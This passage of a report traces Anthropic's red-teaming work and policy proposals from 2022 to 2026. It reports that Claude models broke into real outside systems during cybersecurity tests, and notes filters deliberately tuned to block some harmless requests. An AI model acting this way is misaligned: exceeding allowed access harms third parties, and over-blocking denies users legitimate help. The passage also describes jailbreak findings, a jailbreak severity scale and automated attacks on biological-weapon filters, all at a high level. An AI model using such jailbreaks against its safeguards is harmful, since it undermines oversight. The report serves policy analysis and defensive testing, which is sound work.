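Anthropic wanted companies to combine these methods. They would start with human testers, learn what goes wrong, and then build automated tests that they could run on every new model. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), which Anthropic published six days before the post, showed how this worked in practice.

Anthropic and outside specialists, including Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, first chose what to test. The specialists then asked questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts, before moving on to hostile requests. They tried each prompt several times because answers vary. An earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about voting. Anthropic and the specialists reviewed the results and agreed on about ten fixes. The company ran more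 than a dozen rounds of this testing around the 2024 elections.

To get more coverage, Anthropic gave a language model some of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format. One such test had over 700 questions about European Union elections. Staff checked a random 64 and found 89% generally relevant, which suggests about 80 of the 700 were not.

Anthropic then used the automated test to measure two of its fixes. After adding the date Claude's knowledge ended to Claude's standing instructions, it reported a 47.2% improvement in how often Claude mentioned that date. This was a sensible comparison because the researchers also tested the same model without those instructions. Anthropic credited extra training with a 10.4% improvement in how often Claude sent people to authoritative sources. That result is weaker because it compares Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which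 differ in many ways, so the extra training may not account for all of the improvement.

### Five recommendations

The post ended with five requests to policymakers, which Moen lists:

1. Fund bodies such as NIST to develop technical standards for red teaming.
2. Fund independent government bodies and non-profits that can red team systems in partnership with developers.
3. Encourage a market for professional red teaming, with a process for certifying the firms.
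4. Encourage AI companies to let vetted outside groups red team their systems under safe conditions.
5. Encourage AI companies to tie red teaming to clear policies on the conditions they must meet before they scale up development or release new models.

Anthropic had long asked for NIST to be funded and had already lobbied congressional appropriations subcommittees for it. The fifth recommendation described something already in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so adopting it would have required little change from the company.

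In June 2023 Anthropic wanted the government to mandate external red teaming, but a year later it wanted the government only to encourage it. It may have softened its position because its staff had learned how difficult outside audits were, but it may also have become less supportive of regulation. None of the five recommendations is for companies to publish their red teams' findings, although the policy argument began in 2022 with the problem of secrecy.

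### Who should choose the outside testers?

The fourth recommendation does not specify who does the vetting. Three months earlier, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) had argued that companies should not control which outsiders may test their products. Two of its 23 authors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, had commented on drafts of Anthropic's 2022 paper.

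Longpre and colleagues wrote about systems already in public use. The terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies banned much of the research that exposes flaws, and allowed the companies to close a researcher's account or sue. The group knew of account suspensions at four companies, including Anthropic, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. Anthropic offered a safe harbour for conventional security research, such as work on account break-ins, but not for research that involved making the model misbehave. It also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Anthropic gave selected researchers special access to Claude, but the group thought such programmes were a poor substitute because companies can favour people who share their views.

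They asked companies for two commitments. The first was not to sue researchers who followed set rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second was to try not to penalise those researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if a company did penalise one.

Criminals might claim to be researchers to get these protections. For lawsuits, Longpre and colleagues addressed this well by making protection depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it and crimes could still be prosecuted. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company may have to act before it knows who is attacking. They suggested letting universities or non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. So they also accepted some vetting, but wanted someone other than the company to do it.

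Strict vetting makes sense for biologists testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off. It is much harder to justify for someone checking whether a public chatbot will write hate speech, particularly since Anthropic had let 324 crowdworkers attack its models without knowing what expertise they had. Anthropic had asked for a legal safe harbour for companies in October 2023, but its June 2024 recommendations did not include one for independent researchers. OpenAI had already extended its own safe harbour to academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper.

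## What became of the people and the proposals, mid-2024 to December 2026

### From attacking models to watching people use them

Around Claude's launch in March 2023, the Societal Impacts team tested models before release and tried to guess how people would use them. Field writes that as thousands and then millions of people began using Claude, the team had no way to see what they were doing. So it built Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic and shows Anthropic's staff, for example, that many people are writing video scripts or asking for crossword hints. The team consulted outside civil society organisations about how to study usage without violating users' privacy.

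Clio was also useful for safety work. Miles McCain, who built it, and his teammate Alex Tamkin worked with safeguards staff to look for misuse. They found people generating sexually explicit stories, and a network of bots trying to generate search-engine spam with the free version of Claude. Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed this activity. The 2022 crowdworkers could hardly have found the bots, because a page of spam looks fairly harmless unless you can see how many accounts are requesting it. Anthropic published the findings and stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse.

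Clio covers only conversations, so it can't show whether anyone acted on Claude's bad advice. It also detects a harm only after somebody has tried to cause it, which is too late for biological weapons.

Anthropic therefore still needs red teaming, but its Societal Impacts team no longer seems to do much of it. Anthropic now says the team measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and uses the results to improve its products. Anthropic does not mention red teaming in that description. The team has gathered the views of nearly 81,000 users and run a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude.

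### How independent is the team?

By December 2025 Societal Impacts had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have reasons not to publicise, and to share them with the public and Anthropic's leaders. Two of his recruits, Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa, had been choosing between his team and graduate school, and worried that a company would give them less freedom to publish. He told them that, in his experience so far, the team could publish such findings even when they showed something Anthropic had to fix.

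Field was less sure. The team's work needs Anthropic's approval. Public relations staff stayed with her throughout her visit and would not let her see the team's desks. She pointed out that Anthropic was trying to stay on reasonable terms with the Trump administration, and that an unwelcome report could damage that relationship. The team's members mostly replied that they had no concrete reason to worry yet.

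The Clio findings support them up to a point, because the findings exposed failures in Anthropic's own safeguards. But Anthropic could fix those failures, and publishing them made the company look honest. A finding that threatened sales or relations with the government would be a much harder test.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on March 11, 2026 (Ekpotu, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, 2026). It brings together Societal Impacts, the Frontier Red Team and Economic Research under Jack Clark, who became Head of Public Benefit. Clark now oversees both Societal Impacts and national-security testing, which started in 2023 under separate leadership. Sarah Heck, previously Anthropic's head of external affairs, became head of Public Policy, the team Clark had led in 2023.

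In May, Anthropic (2026) gave the Institute four research areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and AI-driven research and development.

In April 2026, Ganguli still described himself on his personal page as the leader of Societal Impacts. There is no clear public record of what Lovitt does now.

A job advertisement for an Anthropic "practice lead" covering societal impacts and red teaming is probably fiction. It is on a site that appears to belong to Near Future Laboratory (2026), a studio that makes objects and documents from imagined futures. The studio's May 30 newsletter mentioned "a speculative impacts role from an adjacent now".

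### Who leads red teaming for safeguards

Anthropic's Safeguards organisation now does much of the red teaming that protects Claude from misuse. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team of ten people, led by Mrinank Sharma, to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red teaming and model monitoring. The announcement followed the release of Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect and block jailbreaks.

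Sharma announced his resignation on February 9, 2026, NDTV reported. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and at the company, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic does not appear to have publicly named a successor.

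In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) identified Dave Orr, formerly an engineering director at Google DeepMind, as Head of Safeguards, and Logan Graham as the leader of the Frontier Red Team. Automated red teaming was also part of the work of a Robustness Team within Alignment Science, according to an Anthropic job listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness*. In March 2026 researchers published a red-teaming study of models' character on Anthropic's alignment blog. So no single person leads red teaming outside the Frontier Red Team in the way that Ganguli and Lovitt led the 2022 project.

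### Technical standards

Anthropic's first recommendation in June 2024 was to fund bodies such as NIST to write standards for red teaming. President Biden had ordered NIST to do this work, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST now has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests companies' models.

After putting its model Claude Fable 5 back into service in the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It proposed a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, hoping to turn it into a standard that companies and governments could share.

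The draft scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets 0, however easy it is to find. Assessors can raise the level if they think it's too low, but they can't lower it.

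Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a famous software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today scores 0, because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but a rating can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, so assessors have to keep track of what every other widely available tool can do.

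In the 2022 study, people rated attacks from 0 to 4 without a definition of harm and often disagreed. The new scale gives assessors far more guidance, but the draft has no figures on whether different assessors would reach the same score. The scale also grades a jailbreak only after someone has found it, and leaves open how hard a company should look for jailbreaks.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers reported more than 1,700 hours of human attacks on a newer set of filters. They measured how often testers found weaknesses and the shortest time it took to find one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably drew detailed answers to all the test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

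The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has needed far less time with other systems. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. They developed one for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The systems were different, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 1,700 hours, but they suggest that the number of hours means little unless a company also says who was attacking, what they knew and what counted as success.

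A standard can't require a model to be unbreakable, since CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle. A company could get closer with very strict filters, but these would also block harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious and accepted that they would frustrate some legitimate users. A standard that counts only successful attacks would encourage every company to do the same, much as the 2022 harmlessness score rewarded evasive models. The standard would also need to measure wrongly blocked requests.

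### Government and non-profit testers

The second recommendation, for independent government bodies and non-profits that could red team in partnership with developers, has had more success. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of voluntary work between Anthropic, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which began with consultations and grew into continuing access to models at several stages of development. Both bodies tested versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

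Anthropic gave the government testers models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. It also gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses and direct access to the filters' scores. The two sides were in touch daily at critical times.

The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. It restructured its safeguards in response to another, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

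Anthropic and the testers worked together more closely than in the Alignment Research Center's earlier audit, and the company now advises others that deeper access produces better testing. The successes are convincing because they are specific flaws in Anthropic's own product. But the account is Anthropic's, and the company decided what to share, so it lacks the testers' view of how independent they were. In late 2025 Anthropic advertised for a *Technical Policy Lead, Government and Third-Party Safety Partnerships* to manage such relationships.

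The US government has since become more forceful. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Willison cited a report that Graham, Orr and the researcher Nicholas Carlini were due to meet the department on June 15. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice.

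Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

### A market for red teamers

Anthropic had also wanted a market for professional red teaming, with certified firms, and part of that market exists. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws, and opened a programme on the security platform HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable 5.

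Certification is still a proposal. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The company acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It suggested published standards for evaluators, possibly a licensing system, and government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they assess.

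The framework also deals with "evaluator shopping", where a company picks the evaluator likely to be most lenient. Government agencies could rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to companies at random. Anthropic also suggested that evaluators might have to disclose shares they own in AI companies and wait before taking a job with one.

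Automation may shrink the red-teaming market before anyone certifies it. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the people who entered its bug bounties between April and September. The entrants' task was to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

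This is an impressive result on a hard task, but Anthropic built the filters, the attacker and the comparison. It has promised a fuller account that would let others judge whether the bounty hunters had similar information to work with. An automated attacker also doesn't replace the independence of an outside firm, because the public still has to trust a company that runs its own attacker and reports its own score.

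### Outside access becomes a demand for regulation

The fourth recommendation was that companies let vetted outsiders test their systems under safe conditions. In June 2024 Anthropic wanted governments to encourage this. Two years later, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's new framework called on Congress to mandate independent safety testing and to give the government power to block or delay dangerous releases.

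Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the change that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the measures safety advocates had supported so far, such as transparency laws, "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". This may partly explain the cautious wording of 2024, but not why Anthropic had asked for mandatory external red teaming in 2023, when AI's dangers were even harder to demonstrate to politicians.

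The framework would give a large developer six months after the law took effect to bring in at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the company's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report, and could question the company. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information, but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company.

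This largely answers Longpre and colleagues' objection that companies should not choose their own critics, especially if the government assigns the evaluators. But the proposed duties cover only four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They don't cover the discrimination, hate speech and bullying that made up much of the 2022 study, and they offer no safe harbour to an independent researcher who tests a public chatbot without an invitation. They use the term "red teaming" only for attacks on a developer's computer security.

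In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the incidents between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet. Safe testing conditions therefore have to protect other people's computers as well as the model being tested.

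The framework would require outside evaluators with privileged access to maintain security in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. Anthropic has also committed to "embedding" evaluators, giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders normally get. It plans to publish a policy proposal by December 15, 2026 on how to fund them and protect their independence. Protecting their independence will be difficult because someone who works inside a company every day may come to see its problems as the company does.

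### Conditions for releasing a model

The last recommendation was to tie red teaming to conditions that a company must meet before developing or releasing more powerful models. Anthropic based this on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, set out the protections required at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

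Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced public safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from all of its released models. In April, Anthropic (2023) clarified on its page of updates to the policy that it remained "free" to pause development even when the policy did not require it, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the two could differ but thought Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it recommends for everyone. In 2024 Anthropic had recommended that each company set conditions for itself. A condition that applies only when competitors also accept it protects the public much less, although Anthropic could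 reasonably reply that some precautions would put one company at too great a disadvantage if its competitors ignored them.

Outside review has since become stronger. At first Anthropic promised only to "work towards" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports. Since April 29, 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, includes sections on how to select reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should contain.

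Red-team results still feed into these judgements. In its roadmap, Anthropic lists red teaming and bug bounties among the methods it uses to check its protections against weapons-related misuse, and promises to keep those protections at least as rigorous as they are now. It also warns that it can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. The June 2026 framework would let a government agency seek fines or a ban on further releases if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic left open whether the agency could impose these penalties itself or would have to go to court.
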